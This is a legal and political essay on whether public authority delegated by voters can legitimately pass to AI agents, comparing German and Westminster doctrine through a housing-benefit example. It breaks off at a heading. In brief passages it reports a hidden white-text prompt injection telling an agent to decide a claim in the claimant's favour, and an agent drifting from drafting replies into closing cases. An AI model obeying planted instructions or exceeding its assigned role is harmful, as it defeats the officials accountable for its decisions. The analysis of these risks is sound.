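# Whether Democratically Delegated Public Authority Can Legitimately Pass to AI Agents

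## Public authority, delegation and AI agents

Public authority is the state's legal power to make binding decisions about people, such as granting or refusing them something, taxing them or ordering them to act. In a democracy that power starts with voters, who elect a parliament. Parliament passes statutes that create particular powers and give them, usually, to a minister or the head of an agency, who relies on officials to use them day to day. When the holder of a legal power lets someone else exercise it, lawyers call this delegation. If that person passes the power on again, it is called subdelegation.

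Governments have begun to give part of this work to AI agents, software that can plan and carry out a task with little supervision. Nobody expected a minister to read every benefit claim, because officials read them. It is a newer question whether the state's decisions keep their democratic standing when no official reads the claims either. German, British, American and EU lawyers apply different rules to this question, and most of those rules were written long before anyone could hand a decision to software.

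### Why the route matters

*Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes a traditional chain of authority that links civil servants to ministers, ministers to parliament, and parliament to the electorate. Power passes down from the electorate, and explanations go back up. If a caseworker wrongly refuses a claim, the claimant can appeal, a member of parliament can question the minister, and voters can eventually vote the government out. Engin and colleagues concede that this was always slow and incomplete, but anyone could at least name the person at each link.

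German constitutional law requires two connections between an official act and the voters, as the legal scholar Engel (2026) explains in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. A statute must support the act, and the person who acts must hold office through appointments that lead back to parliament. Parliament could fairly easily write a statute that covers a computer's output, but the appointment requirement looks harder to meet.

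The usual terms for discussing whether good outcomes are enough to make democratic decisions legitimate come from the political scientist Fritz Scharpf. In *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, Scharpf (1998) asked what could give people a moral duty to obey a decision they dislike, and took two answers from Lincoln's Gettysburg Address. The first is input legitimacy, or government by the people, in which decisions bind because they originate in the preferences of the people they bind. The second is output legitimacy, or government for the people, in which decisions bind because they serve the common interest and solve problems that people cannot solve alone. Later writers added "throughput" legitimacy, which concerns the quality of the procedure between input and output.

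The case for AI agents rests mostly on the results they may deliver. They may be faster and more consistent than a tired caseworker, and they may reliably apply rules that an understaffed office applies only patchily. Much therefore depends on whether good results can make up for flaws in how authority was delegated. Scharpf (2003), in *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, thought they could not fully do so. He argued that democracies differ in how they combine legitimacy based on results with legitimacy based on citizens' input, but that all of them rely on electoral accountability. Independent central banks and regulators come closest to an exception, since they make real policy choices without facing voters. Even there, legislation normally sets their purposes and the means they may use, and a parliament that dislikes the results can usually reverse their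 choices or end their independence. Anyone who wants to give power to an AI agent will probably cite this precedent, but it supports delegation only under similar conditions.

Scharpf also held that the need for justification rises with what is at stake. A policy that interferes with someone's liberty or property needs a stronger argument than one that leaves everybody better off. By that standard, an agent that orders a tenant to repay money needs a great deal of justification, while one that sorts the post needs very little.

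An experiment that Engel ran with two colleagues offers some evidence on whether people value input legitimacy for its own sake. Participants earned money at a tedious task and owed 30% of it in tax, which went to one of ten organisations. By default a random draw picked the recipient, but participants could pay a little to gain a say. The more influence they got, the more they would pay for it and the more faithfully they paid the tax. Most of them also believed, correctly, that the others would vote for organisations they themselves found acceptable, and Engel concluded that they wanted the vote mainly as a way to get the result. If citizens in general are like this, they might accept AI agents that produce the results they want. However, a donation in a laboratory is very different from a refused benefit, and what people will put up with does not settle what a state may justifiably do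 to them.

### What an AI agent is and what it may do

An AI agent is an AI system that receives a goal, plans its own steps and acts through other software with little human direction. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses a similar definition in *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is and does?*, but reserves the term "agentic AI" for systems in which several agents divide up a task and work on it together over longer periods. The difference matters for questions of legal power mainly because it is harder to tell which agent took a given step when several are involved.

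GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot, answers only from official guidance, according to *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). It can misinform someone, but it cannot refuse them anything, as an agent with public authority might. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* uses the example of arranging a meeting to show how software can take on more than a chatbot does. At the lowest level, the software suggests times and a person sends the invitations. At the next, it drafts the invitation for a person to approve. At the third, it schedules the meeting itself from a general instruction. At the highest, it monitors people's calendars and reschedules as they change, referring only exceptions to a human.

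In a state decision, an agent may have any of four roles:

- Drafting. The agent writes text that an official may adopt, change or throw away. It might gather public sources and internal guidance and turn them into policy options, and the US Department of Transportation has used AI to draft rules.
- Recommending. The agent reads a grant application, checks it against the eligibility rules and proposes an answer, and an official then gives the answer.
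- Deciding. The agent's answer is the one that binds. A resident applies for a parking permit, the agent refuses it, and the refusal takes effect without anyone else considering it.
- Executing. The agent carries out what someone has already decided, for instance by paying out a grant after an official has approved it.

An AI agent can go from drafting to executing, or from recommending to deciding, even though nobody chose to change its formal role. The Canadian guide gives the example of an agent that drafts replies to the public and routes their cases but is not supposed to close any. Certain replies automatically mark a case as closed in the ticketing software, so during a busy period the agent starts to trigger closures. Some people get incomplete service, and employees have to reopen the cases. The Government of Canada also warns that under workload pressure employees may come to treat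 an agent's recommendations as decisions.

### How far governments have gone

The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) has the broadest figures. Of the 36 member countries surveyed, 35 use AI somewhere in central government. Of these, 31 use it for internal processes, 27 in public services and 13 in policymaking. Generative AI mostly does low-risk work such as drafting and search. Controls lag behind use, with 14 countries requiring a risk assessment before deployment and 11 auditing systems afterwards. But the survey covers 2023 and 2024, so it provides little evidence about agents, and neither Germany nor the United States took part.

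More recent official documents deal with agents directly. The Australian state of New South Wales tells its agencies, in Digital NSW's *AI agent usage and deployment guidance* (2025), that people will move from doing tasks to managing the agents that do them. Canada's federal guidance favours narrow internal uses in which public servants make the final decisions. The Australian Government's *Agentic AI addendum*, which the Digital Transformation Agency (2026) announced in June, goes further. It allows for decisions that agents make autonomously over several steps, and requires agencies to make a human accountable for them. Estonia plans to give AI agents digital identities so that it can track their decisions, as Aldane (2026) reported in *Estonia set to be first country to create digital identities for AI agents*. In Britain, the AI company Anthropic is working with the government on an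 agentic assistant that will guide people through official processes, starting with jobseekers.

The United Arab Emirates has set the boldest target. According to the UAE Government's *Agentic AI for Government Services* (2026), it requires agentic AI in half of its government sectors, services and operations by 2028, and expects the systems to make decisions as well as carry out tasks. This may show what is administratively possible, but because the UAE is not a democracy, it cannot show whether power delegated by voters may legitimately pass to AI agents.

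In 2026, officials from several governments formed the OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, under the OECD's committee of senior digital government officials. In *Governing with agentic AI* (2026), the group reported that its members come from different legal and administrative traditions and do not expect agents to develop in the same way everywhere. They do agree that the technology could bring real value and that its capabilities are growing faster than the arrangements to govern it. The democracies in these documents mostly still use agents for drafting, recommending and limited execution, though some are writing rules for a time when agents make decisions.

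### Tools, delegates and office-holders

Whether an agent "has" public authority depends partly on which of three legal relationships it stands in.

An official who uses a tool still makes the decision. Engel points out that states have always governed with technology, such as the software tax offices use to pick suspicious returns for audit and the traffic lights that long ago replaced policemen at junctions. Hardly anyone thinks a traffic light holds public authority, because officials chose in advance what it would do, leaving it no discretion.

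When someone delegates a power, the delegate's own choice becomes the decision. If a minister delegates the award of grants to an agency, the agency weighs the applications and may reach answers she would not have reached.

Finally, an office is a standing post to which the law attaches powers and duties, and which outlasts whoever holds it. The person who holds it exercises those powers in their own name and can lose the post. Albania's government announced in 2025 that it had appointed an AI system to such an office, as a minister. Most governments do not propose this and describe their AI agents as tools, but an agent with enough discretion starts to look like a delegate, whatever its owner calls it.

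### A housing-benefit claim

In a hypothetical case, a tenant with irregular earnings claims housing benefit from an authority that has given an AI agent the goal of settling claims. The agent collects her payroll, tenancy and tax records from other government systems and assesses the claim against a formula in the statute. It finds that she earned too much to qualify and that the authority overpaid her for the previous three months. The statute also lets the authority pay a hardship supplement at its discretion, and the agent considers her circumstances and decides against one. It then sends her the refusal and orders her to repay the overpayment, and no official looks at the file before the letter goes out.

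Collecting the records and sending the letter are the easy parts. The assessment matters more, but if the facts are right, the formula gives one correct answer, and a court can check it. The hardship supplement is discretionary, meaning the law lets the decision-maker choose among several outcomes, so two conscientious officials might disagree about it and both act lawfully. The repayment order is a new decision that takes money from someone, even though it looks like follow-through, and on Scharpf's reasoning it needs the strongest justification.

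### Three tests and the sceptic's argument

Doctrines on delegation use quite different terms, but much of their content amounts to three tests. Authorisation is a legal basis for the decision, traceable to voters. Control is the ability to direct and stop the decision-maker. Answerability means that someone must explain the decision and bear the consequences if it was wrong. A human caseworker routinely meets all three tests. A statute and an appointment authorise her, her superiors can instruct her or take the file away, and she and her minister must answer for what she does.

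The sceptical argument about AI agents then runs as follows:

1. Public authority passes legitimately to a new decision-maker only if authorisation, control and answerability all hold for the decisions it makes.
2. When an AI agent makes the decisions, at least one of them fails.
3. So public authority cannot legitimately pass to an AI agent.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who disputes it has to reject a premise or argue that one does not apply.

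Defenders who put results first challenge premise 1. They can argue that if the agent treats tenants more accurately and more equally than the old office did, the gain may make up for a weaker link to voters. Engel leans partly this way. He holds that using AI does not in itself make public power legitimate or illegitimate, and that better enforcement of the law can raise legitimacy while unsuitable methods lower it. The natural reply is Scharpf's view that one kind of legitimacy cannot fully replace the other.

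The officials who write guidance on agents in effect dispute premise 2. Under the Government of Canada's guidance, a designated human owner is always accountable, even when the agent acts by itself, and staff must be able to pause or disable the agent from outside. On this view, the tests apply to the whole arrangement around the agent, and the agent need not pass them alone. Engin and colleagues think this is not enough for some decisions. They argue that even if an algorithm's actions can be logged and inspected, a person must still bear responsibility for them, and that person must take part in the decision itself where fundamental rights, coercion, irreversible harm or moral judgement in context are at stake. Their claim is narrower than the sceptic's, since it would leave the records and probably the formula to the agent, but would very likely keep a human in the hardship decision.

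A third group accepts both premises but denies that any power has passed. They say the authority decided and the agent was its instrument. This is plausible for the formula but harder to believe for the supplement, because nobody at the authority ever formed a view about this tenant.

Sceptics also disagree among themselves about which test fails. Official doubts are easiest to find about control. In October 2026 Britain's AI minister told parliament that the country must prepare for serious incidents in which agents "behave unexpectedly or act beyond their instructions", as Narayan (2026) put it in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*. Engel notes that a claimant could use white type on a white page to hide an instruction to decide in her favour, which the software would read and a supervisor would not. He and his colleagues also put moral dilemmas to four language models and then told the models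 which moral principles to apply. One model followed the instructions readily, while another barely changed its answers. Trolley problems differ from hardship claims, but an authority that cannot reliably tell its agent how to weigh hardship does not control that part of the decision.

Better engineering might fix all of these control problems, however, and a sceptic who relies on control alone would then have to concede. Parliament can fix a lack of authorisation by passing a statute, if the constitution allows it. Answerability is the hardest to fix, because making an agent more capable doesn't make it any more able to lose its job or face a parliamentary committee. If a named human owner can answer for a decision she never saw, premise 2 is seriously weakened.

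## Germany: the chain of democratic legitimation

Article 20(2) of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, provides that all state authority "emanates from the people", who exercise it through elections and other votes and through separate legislative, executive and judicial bodies. Article 79(3) protects this principle from constitutional amendment, so no majority in parliament could lawfully make official decisions independent of the voters. But Article 20(2) leaves open how a housing officer, for example, gets her authority from the people, and German lawyers have debated this for decades.

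In *Kontexte der Demokratie*, the Swiss legal historian Kley traces the answer that prevailed to Roman Herzog and Ernst-Wolfgang Böckenförde, two professors who sat on the Federal Constitutional Court. Böckenförde held that every exercise of state power must lead back to the people, and that an unbroken chain of legitimation secures this. At the federal level, voters elect parliament, parliament elects the chancellor, the chancellor chooses the ministers, and ministers appoint senior officials, who appoint junior ones.

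Kley distinguishes this from delegation, in which a minister transfers a competence to someone else. The chain transfers no competence, because the law itself gave the housing office the job of deciding claims, and the chain only justifies its doing so. A German lawyer would therefore first ask whether whatever decides the claim has enough legitimation to do so, rather than whether the office may transfer its power to an AI agent.

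### The strands and the required level

Böckenförde divided legitimation into three strands. The functional-institutional strand comes from the constitution, which sets up an executive alongside parliament and the courts and so entitles it to act for the people. This strand legitimates the housing authority as an institution, but does not determine who inside it may refuse a claim.

The personal strand concerns how office-holders are appointed. The Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2019) restated the test in a judgment on the EU's banking union. An office-holder has full personal legitimation if the people or parliament elected her, or if someone with such legitimation appointed her or agreed to her appointment.

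The substantive strand concerns what officials decide. Statutes bind them, and higher authorities supervise them and can give them instructions.

Two of the Court's decisions, which German lawyers cite by volume and page, did much to shape the test. BVerfGE 83, 60, from 1990, concerned a Hamburg law that let foreign residents vote for the city's district assemblies. The Court held that the assemblies exercised state power, which only the German people could legitimate, and that an election in which foreigners voted could not do so. The legal scholar Becker's *The Principle of Democracy* concludes more generally that only the people can legitimate state authority. On this view, an authority could not justify its AI agent by citing a survey showing that claimants were satisfied, since claimants are not "the people" in the constitutional sense.

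In BVerfGE 93, 37 (1995), the Court reviewed a Schleswig-Holstein law that gave the staff of public authorities a say in personnel matters and sent disputes to a conciliation board that was not bound by instructions. The Court found this incompatible with the democratic principle. It held that officials must be able to act on the government's behalf and under its instructions, because otherwise the government cannot take responsibility for them before parliament and the people. Where an office-holder is appointed by a body in which only some members have full legitimation, the Court also required a double majority, meaning that most of the members who form the winning majority must have full legitimation. People without personal legitimation may therefore take part, provided they cannot determine the result. The double majority rule was made for committees, but the same reasoning would require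 that when an official works with an AI agent, her judgement decides the matter and not the agent's.

The Court assesses the strands of legitimation only in combination, by how effective the people's influence is overall, and does not require each strand to be fully satisfied. German lawyers call the required degree of influence a "level of legitimation". The Court has never quantified this level, and it leaves much to judgement in the particular case.

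### Which acts need legitimation

The requirement of democratic legitimation covers all official conduct that has the character of a decision. Becker explains that this includes binding acts towards citizens and internal acts that prepare or contribute to them. The Bundesverfassungsgericht likewise requires a justification for lowering the level of legitimation even where an act has no direct effect outside the authority and only creates the conditions for the authority's work.

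The doctrine therefore covers many uses of AI agents. It clearly covers an agent that decides claims. It probably also covers one that recommends a refusal, because the recommendation prepares a binding act, so an authority cannot avoid the doctrine merely by calling its agent an assistant. The recommendation may still be legitimate if a properly appointed official considers it and then decides for herself. Summarising published guidance or transferring money that an official has already approved would rarely raise the issue, since neither involves a decision about anyone.

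### Testing an AI agent against each strand

The requirement of functional-institutional legitimation is easy to meet. As long as the agent works within the housing authority's legal remit, the decision still comes from a body that the constitution recognises. But the same would be true if the authority's cleaner made the decision, so this form of legitimation cannot be enough on its own.

Nobody appoints an AI agent, but a defender could reply that an official with full legitimation chose the software, tested it and switched it on, and that the Court accepts office-holders whose appointment such an official merely agreed to. The closest comparison is a case from Lower Saxony, which had let private companies run psychiatric hospitals where the companies' employees decided on measures that restricted patients' fundamental rights. According to the Niedersächsischer Staatsgerichtshof's *Pressemitteilung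 zu dem Urteil vom 05.12.2008* (2008), the state's constitutional court found a breach of the democratic principle because state authorities had no influence on who these employees were. The state did have supervisors on site in the institutions for offenders, but the court held that they could not make up for the missing legitimation.

The judgment supports arguments both for and against AI agents. It suggests that having an official watch the agent at work does not repair the personal strand. But the court objected that the state had no say in selecting the hospital employees, and an authority that examines and approves a particular model does have a say in selecting it. Still, the state could have appointed the employees itself, and it is doubtful whether choosing a product is the same kind of act as appointing a person. The authority would also have to repeat its approval whenever the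 supplier replaced the model, or a model it never chose would soon be deciding its cases.

The agent may do better than the official on the substantive strand, if the aim is for each decision to follow parliament's will without distortion. A caseworker can misremember the formula, and a ministry's new instruction may take months to change habits in every local office, whereas a software change can reach all cases on the same day.

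This argument works best for deterministic programs, which follow fixed rules and always give the same output for the same input. In *Germany*, a survey of automated administration, Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026) report that German authorities mainly use such programs, and that these make each step traceable and the result predictable. Engel's experiments with moral instructions suggest that an agent built on a language model is harder to bind. Such an agent may still be easier to bind than a person when it calculates a benefit by formula, since the authority can check its sums against a conventional program. It may not be easier to bind when an instruction concerns how much weight to give illness or debt.

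### Whether one strand can make up for another

Becker argues that the strands may offset each other but cannot wholly replace each other. In his example, a detailed statute that leaves an official little discretion can compensate for the many appointments between her and parliament. An AI agent, however, is outside the chain of appointments altogether, so on Becker's reading even the most detailed statute would not be enough by itself.

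Simple decisions can avoid this problem. German law treats the signal of an automatic traffic light as an administrative order. The light has not been appointed to any office, but the legitimation of the officials who set its rules carries over to each signal. The same could be true of a benefit formula that officials have translated into code and approved. This reasoning requires the officials' earlier choices to have fixed the outcome, so the more an agent decides for itself, the less its decisions can draw on the officials' legitimation.

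The Bundesverfassungsgericht has also become more flexible than Becker's formula suggests. It accepts limited departures from the usual model, including *Einflussknicke* (kinks in the line of influence). Effective judicial review or special rights of parliamentary control can compensate for them, as long as parliament can change or repeal the legal basis. But each departure needs a justification, and none may undermine popular sovereignty. Some tasks are too politically important to remove from the government's responsibility. The Court warned that removing them would give influence over the administration to bodies that nobody controls and that answer to nobody.

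The standard example of a justified exception is the European Central Bank. The Court accepted the bank's independence because experience in Germany and academic research both indicated that an independent central bank protects the value of money better than politicians who need short-term approval. Supporters of AI agents could make a similar argument from results, but they would need comparable evidence for a specific task. The bank is also an odd precedent because its leaders are properly appointed people whom governments may not instruct, whereas an authority can instruct an AI agent as it likes but there is no appointment. The Court's reasons for tolerating a lack of instructions do not automatically justify a lack of appointment.

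BVerfGE 107, 59 is a better precedent for delegating public authority to AI agents. This 2002 decision concerned two public water boards in North Rhine-Westphalia, the Lippeverband and the Emschergenossenschaft. A 1990 reform had given their employees the right to name a third of the members of certain governing bodies. These representatives helped exercise state power, including power over private land, without personal legitimation in the usual sense. The Court allowed this, describing the democratic principle as open to other arrangements outside ordinary state and municipal administration and accepting that the employees' participation could make the boards more effective. In Becker's summary, parliament's will takes effect only when someone implements it, so whatever makes implementation more efficient supports democratic legitimation.

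If that is right, more accurate application of a statute by software should count too. But the analogy is limited, because the employees were in the minority, the law bound them, and bodies in which they had no seats supervised the decisions. Becker doubts that efficiency justified giving them votes, since a channel for passing on information might have been enough. More importantly, the Court kept the strict standard for ordinary state and municipal administration, which normally includes a housing-benefit office.

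### Is the chain too hierarchical?

Kley argues that such exceptions show the chain has become superfluous theory. The water boards, the chambers of notaries and the federal film-funding agency all lacked complete personal legitimation. Each time, he says, the Court found some substitute without making clear how it had chosen it. He also finds the idea's monarchical origin awkward. Before lawyers applied legitimacy to democracies, it justified the rule of monarchs, who held a God-given title and handed it down within their dynasty. In the chain model, legitimacy still comes down from a single source, since only parliament can pass it on, and participation by the people a decision affects counts for little.

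Defenders of the chain can reply that hierarchy protects political equality. Every citizen has the same vote for parliament, but not every citizen sits on a water board or has time to attend consultations. Becker similarly notes that self-governing bodies privilege a particular group over the general electorate. On this view, a minister's power to instruct the whole administration gives an ordinary vote its value. The Court's exceptions need not show that the rule is empty, because the Court has said openly that it cares about the effectiveness of legitimation and not its form, although Kley is surely right that this makes its decisions hard to predict.

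The criticism is weaker support for giving authority to AI agents than it may seem. The critics mostly want more people to take part in public decisions, as employees with their own knowledge and interests did on the water boards, but an AI agent represents nobody. Agents might even make the administration more hierarchical, because a government could carry out an instruction everywhere without relying on officials, whom German law requires to object to unlawful orders.

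### What parliament must settle itself

Even a fully legitimated official may not decide everything. Under the essential-matters doctrine, parliament must itself settle questions essential to the exercise of fundamental rights, rather than leave them to the executive or to self-governing bodies. The reason is again democratic responsibility. According to the Bundesverfassungsgericht, where the people do not decide directly, only what someone can answer for in parliament has democratic legitimation.

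For AI, this suggests that parliament would have to decide whether software may refuse people money they need to live on, and set at least the main criteria and safeguards. It can hardly legislate about every technical detail. The hard cases are in between, such as how much debt counts as hardship, or how unlikely a claimant's story must be before the agent rejects it. Officials used to settle these questions case by case or in internal guidelines that others could read. With an AI agent, the answer may come from a contractor's written instructions or from the training of a model that no legislator has examined. If such a choice in practice determines who gets the money, the doctrine gives a good reason to put it in a statute, or at least to set a statutory standard against which a court can test it.

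### Section 35a and full automation

Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act is more definite about many individual decisions. Since 2017, it has allowed a federal authority to issue such a decision entirely by automatic means if a legal provision permits this and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. An authority has discretion if it can choose what to do once the legal conditions are met. It has a margin of judgement in the few areas where courts defer to its assessment of whether those conditions are met, as they partly do with examination marks.

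According to Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, the rule mainly serves to limit and caution the legislator. It also ensures that the legislator, not the administration, selects suitable procedures. Very few such procedures exist so far. The main examples are broadcasting fee notices and vehicle registration. The permission need not come from a statute alone, and for vehicles it comes from a statute together with a government regulation. So section 35a does not guarantee that parliament has considered every use.

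Some lawyers saw a deeper problem, because an administrative decision is traditionally a declaration of will, and with full automation nobody seems to declare anything. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer point out that German law already recognises approvals that take effect when an authority lets a deadline pass without responding. A binding decision can therefore arise without any official forming a view, so the absence of a human will cannot by itself make an automated decision impossible. That absence may still make the decision illegitimate where the law was meant to ensure that someone formed a view.

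The boundary in section 35a is hard to draw because some legal terms give the authority no discretion and yet require a difficult evaluation. Whether there is a "prevailing public interest", for example, has one correct answer in law, and a court can review it in full. Several scholars would like to exclude such terms from automation, but the history of the provision does not support reading that exclusion into it. This hardly mattered when authorities used only fixed rules, because no program could have applied such terms. A language model can produce a reasoned answer, which removes a practical barrier that the drafters could rely on in 2017 and leaves more work to the legislator who permits each procedure.

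Some discretionary decisions may be open to automation. One example is when the facts leave only one lawful choice, which German lawyers call a reduction of discretion to zero. Another is when an authority has bound itself through internal rules to treat like cases alike, though Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer call this situation borderline.

An authority that automates a decision without the necessary legal provision acts unlawfully, but most scholars think the decision is still effective until someone challenges it. Courts may disregard the error if it made no difference to the outcome. The error is more serious if the decision required discretion, because the agent has not exercised it as the law demanded, and the decision may be void from the start. None of this applies to software that only supports an official. German law places few restrictions on such software, although Fraenkel-Haeberle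 and Langer warn that officials may stop using their discretion and accept whatever it recommends.

### How the states differ

Seven German states, including Hesse and Schleswig-Holstein, copied section 35a into their own law. Bavaria's 2022 Digital Act omits the section's ban on automating discretion and its requirement for a further legal provision. Instead, authorities must regularly check that their decision-making algorithms are appropriate, objective and cost-effective, and must offer people advice and hearings in non-digital form. In the terms of the Court's doctrine, Bavaria replaces section 35a's prior permission with supervision.

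Schleswig-Holstein has added a law on AI in public administration that lets people demand human review of an AI decision. The *Gesetz zur Anwendung von Künstlicher Intelligenz in der Verwaltung*, an opposition bill that the Greens' parliamentary group introduced in Hesse's state parliament in May 2025, would combine a similar right with wider permission to automate. It would allow authorities to issue decisions entirely through AI systems without a separate legal provision for each procedure. Where an authority has discretion, full automation would remain unlawful unless a settled practice already binds the authority to a particular answer in similar cases. Going beyond that would require a formal statute, which fits the essential-matters doctrine well.

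The bill also gives the recipient a month to demand human review, free of charge. If the recipient does so, the bill treats the original decision as though the authority had never given notice of it, and only a natural person may issue a new one. That person must also check the information that software prepared. This goes further than asking an official to look over a refusal, because the refusal no longer stands during the review.

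The right only partly repairs the chain of legitimation, because it brings in a properly appointed official only for people who object. Those who don't understand the letter or have no energy for a dispute are left with the agent's decision. The exception for settled practice is also a problem, because if an agent decides thousands of cases, its own pattern of decisions could come to look like the practice that is supposed to bind it. The exception seems defensible only if the practice comes from decisions officials made or guidelines they adopted.

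### The housing-benefit claim under German law

The tenant's claim would fall under section 31a of the Tenth Book of the Social Code rather than section 35a, because social benefits have their own procedural code. Section 31a is the looser counterpart of section 35a and lets an authority fully automate a decision if nothing about the individual case calls for an official to deal with it. The authority must also consider relevant facts the tenant supplies that the automated procedure would miss. If her payroll record shows a high figure because her employer paid three months' arrears at once, and she has explained this, the agent must not ignore her explanation.

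If the facts are correct, the refusal under the formula is probably acceptable. Parliament set the formula, officials approved the program that applies it, and a court can check the whole calculation. It matters little that the agent was never appointed, because it had no discretion.

The repayment order needs more care because German social law may require the authority to ask whether the tenant was entitled to rely on the money, depending on why it overpaid her. The answer can depend on what she knew and what the authority told her, which is a fairly strong reason for an official to look at the file.

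For the hardship supplement, nearly everything that could compensate for the missing appointment is weak. The statute deliberately leaves the decision open, so it binds the agent only loosely. Judicial review offers less than it does for the formula, because a court will check whether the authority exercised its discretion properly but will not normally substitute its own choice. Section 31a does not mention discretion, but its test is whether the case gives a reason for an official to step in, and a request to weigh one tenant's circumstances seems to be such a reason.

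The authority could narrow the problem by adopting guidelines, for example that it always pays the supplement to families with a disabled child if their rent exceeds a set share of their income. An agent could then grant the supplement in those cases, because officials have in effect already made the choice. Refusals are harder to automate. Parliament gave the authority discretion partly so that it could respond to unforeseen hardship, and a tenant who fits none of the listed categories may be suffering such hardship. Under present doctrine, an official in the chain of legitimation should still consider her case.

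Parliament could try to change this by expressly allowing the agent to decide hardship cases. That would satisfy the requirement of a legal basis, but the Constitutional Court could still ask whether the level of legitimation was high enough and what justified lowering it. A shortage of staff might be a reason to automate the formula so that officials have time for hardship cases, but it is a much weaker reason to leave those cases to the agent.

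## Westminster systems: ministerial responsibility

In Britain and countries that adopted its parliamentary system, such as Australia and New Zealand, ministers normally sit in parliament and need its support to stay in office. A British lawyer is more likely to ask which minister answers to parliament for a benefits officer's actions than to ask, as a German lawyer does, whether an unbroken line of appointments connects the officer with the voters.

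Ministerial responsibility is the convention that a minister answers to parliament for what the department does. Politicians regard it as binding, although no court enforces it. In January 1943 a member of parliament asked why the Home Office would not name an official who had done wrong. Herbert Morrison, the Home Secretary, replied that the minister is responsible to parliament and should take responsibility if his officers do wrong (Hansard, 1943). The convention therefore shields officials from public blame while giving parliament a minister to question.

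A minister can answer for a department's mistake without resigning over it. In 1954, after officials had mishandled the sale of farmland at Crichel Down, the Home Secretary, David Maxwell Fyfe, told parliament that ministers need not defend misconduct they did not know about or approve. The minister must still tell parliament what happened and account for it. A minister could do the same for an AI agent's mistakes, provided someone in the department can find out what went wrong.

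Yong (2026) argues in *Bureaucracy and Distrust* that constitutional scholars have largely neglected the civil service because the doctrine of ministerial responsibility directs attention to ministers. Officials' main duty is to support ministers, and Yong thinks this duty crowds out other norms that the civil service has quietly maintained. An official who warns her manager that a rule is producing absurd refusals is useful to the minister, but the doctrine gives her no separate role. A lawyer who looks only at the doctrine could easily overlook what a department loses when software replaces her.

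### The official as the minister's alter ego

In *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works* (1943), the Court of Appeal explained why officials may use a minister's powers. An official had signed a wartime notice requisitioning a food factory, and the owners objected that the responsible minister had never considered their case himself. Lord Greene, who gave the judgment, held that ministers have far too many functions to consider every case personally, and that an official's decision counts constitutionally as the minister's own.

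Lawyers therefore call the official the minister's alter ego, and say that in law the minister has not delegated anything. In *R v Skinner* (1968), a drink-driving case in which an official had approved a breath-testing device in the Home Secretary's name, Lord Justice Widgery said that the official acts as the minister himself. Because the power stays with the minister, the usual rule against passing on a delegated power does not apply.

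Lord Greene justified this by the minister's duty to answer to parliament. That duty covers the choice of official, so a minister who gave an important matter to someone too junior to handle it competently would have to answer for that too. By the same logic, a minister would have to answer for giving hardship claims to an unsuitable AI agent.

The British civil service still operates on this principle, as Antonia Romeo (2026) said in *Rewiring the State and the Future Civil Service*, a lecture she gave in November as Cabinet Secretary, the country's most senior civil servant. She described it as the principle that officials' and ministers' decisions are not distinct, and said that civil servants have no legal personality separate from the minister. An official who adopts an agent's recommendation therefore makes the minister's decision, and the minister answers for it just as if the official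 had worked from a paper file. It is much less clear what follows when no official has made the decision.

### Powers a minister must use personally

Romeo's summary is slightly too broad, because a statute can require the minister to decide in person, as the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 expressly does for interception warrants. When a statute is less explicit, it is harder for courts to determine whether it imposes this requirement.

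The leading case is the UK Supreme Court's *R v Adams* (2020). The British government detained Gerry Adams, who later led the Irish republican party Sinn Féin, without trial in 1973, and he was convicted of two attempts to escape. The legislation gave the Secretary of State for Northern Ireland the power to order his detention, but a junior minister had made the order. Decades later the government released a 1974 legal opinion suggesting that the Secretary of State had to consider each case himself. Adams appealed, and the Court quashed both convictions.

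Lord Kerr relied mainly on the wording. The legislation dealt separately with making an order and signing it, and let junior ministers sign. He saw no obvious reason to separate the two if junior ministers could also make the order. He also thought parliament would have wanted the Secretary of State to decide personally on detention without trial, potentially for life, and he saw no evidence that this would have been an impossible burden. He added, although the decision did not depend on it, that courts should not presume *Carltona* applies, but should consider the statute's framework, its wording and the importance of its subject.

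In *Escape from Carltona* (2020), a post on Administrative Law Matters, the legal scholar Daly noted that the judgment cast doubt on the future of the Carltona principle. Illingworth complained in *Medieval institutions* that such an open-ended approach creates acute practical problems. The complaint has some force because a department needs to know before it acts which decisions its officials may make.

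Parliament retrospectively reversed the Supreme Court's ruling in *R v Adams* in 2023 (Policy Exchange, a think tank, *Misjudging Parliaments reversal of the Supreme Courts judgment in R v Adams*). The government then proposed new clauses to the same end. It called *Carltona* vital in a written statement and said the clauses would treat a junior minister's detention order as the Secretary of State's own, as though that had always been the law (UK Parliament, *The Northern Ireland Troubles Bill*, 2025). The bill passed its second reading in the House of Lords in December 2026 (The Irish Times, *Troubles legislation passes second reading in House of Lords despite Conservative amendment*, 2026).

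The government also argued that the Secretary of State would certainly have made the same decisions on the same material. Under the Court's reading, this would not have saved the order, because its validity depended on who made it. If parliament had required the minister to decide, an AI agent's decisions would be invalid for the same reason, even if they always matched the minister's.

The High Court of Australia's *Davis v Minister for Immigration, Citizenship, Migrant Services and Multicultural Affairs* (2023) concerned officials who merely sorted requests. The Migration Act let the immigration minister personally replace a tribunal's decision with one more favourable to the applicant if he thought this was in the public interest. The law firm Ashurst explains that the minister had told officials to pass on only requests that raised "exceptional circumstances" and to finalise the rest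 themselves. The two appellants' requests never reached the minister, as Daly recounts. The Court held by six to one that the instructions were invalid and that the officials' "decisions" exceeded the government's executive power, according to the Australian Government Solicitor's *Constitutional case*.

An official who finds that someone's circumstances are not exceptional has already weighed much of what the minister was supposed to weigh, even though a department might call this sorting administrative support. For these applicants, the official's finding ended the matter. *Davis* is therefore a warning about AI agents that only triage cases, which governments tend to regard as a modest use. An agent can check whether a form is complete, but if it closes requests that it finds undeserving, it may be using a power that parliament denied even to officials.

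### Whether software can be an alter ego

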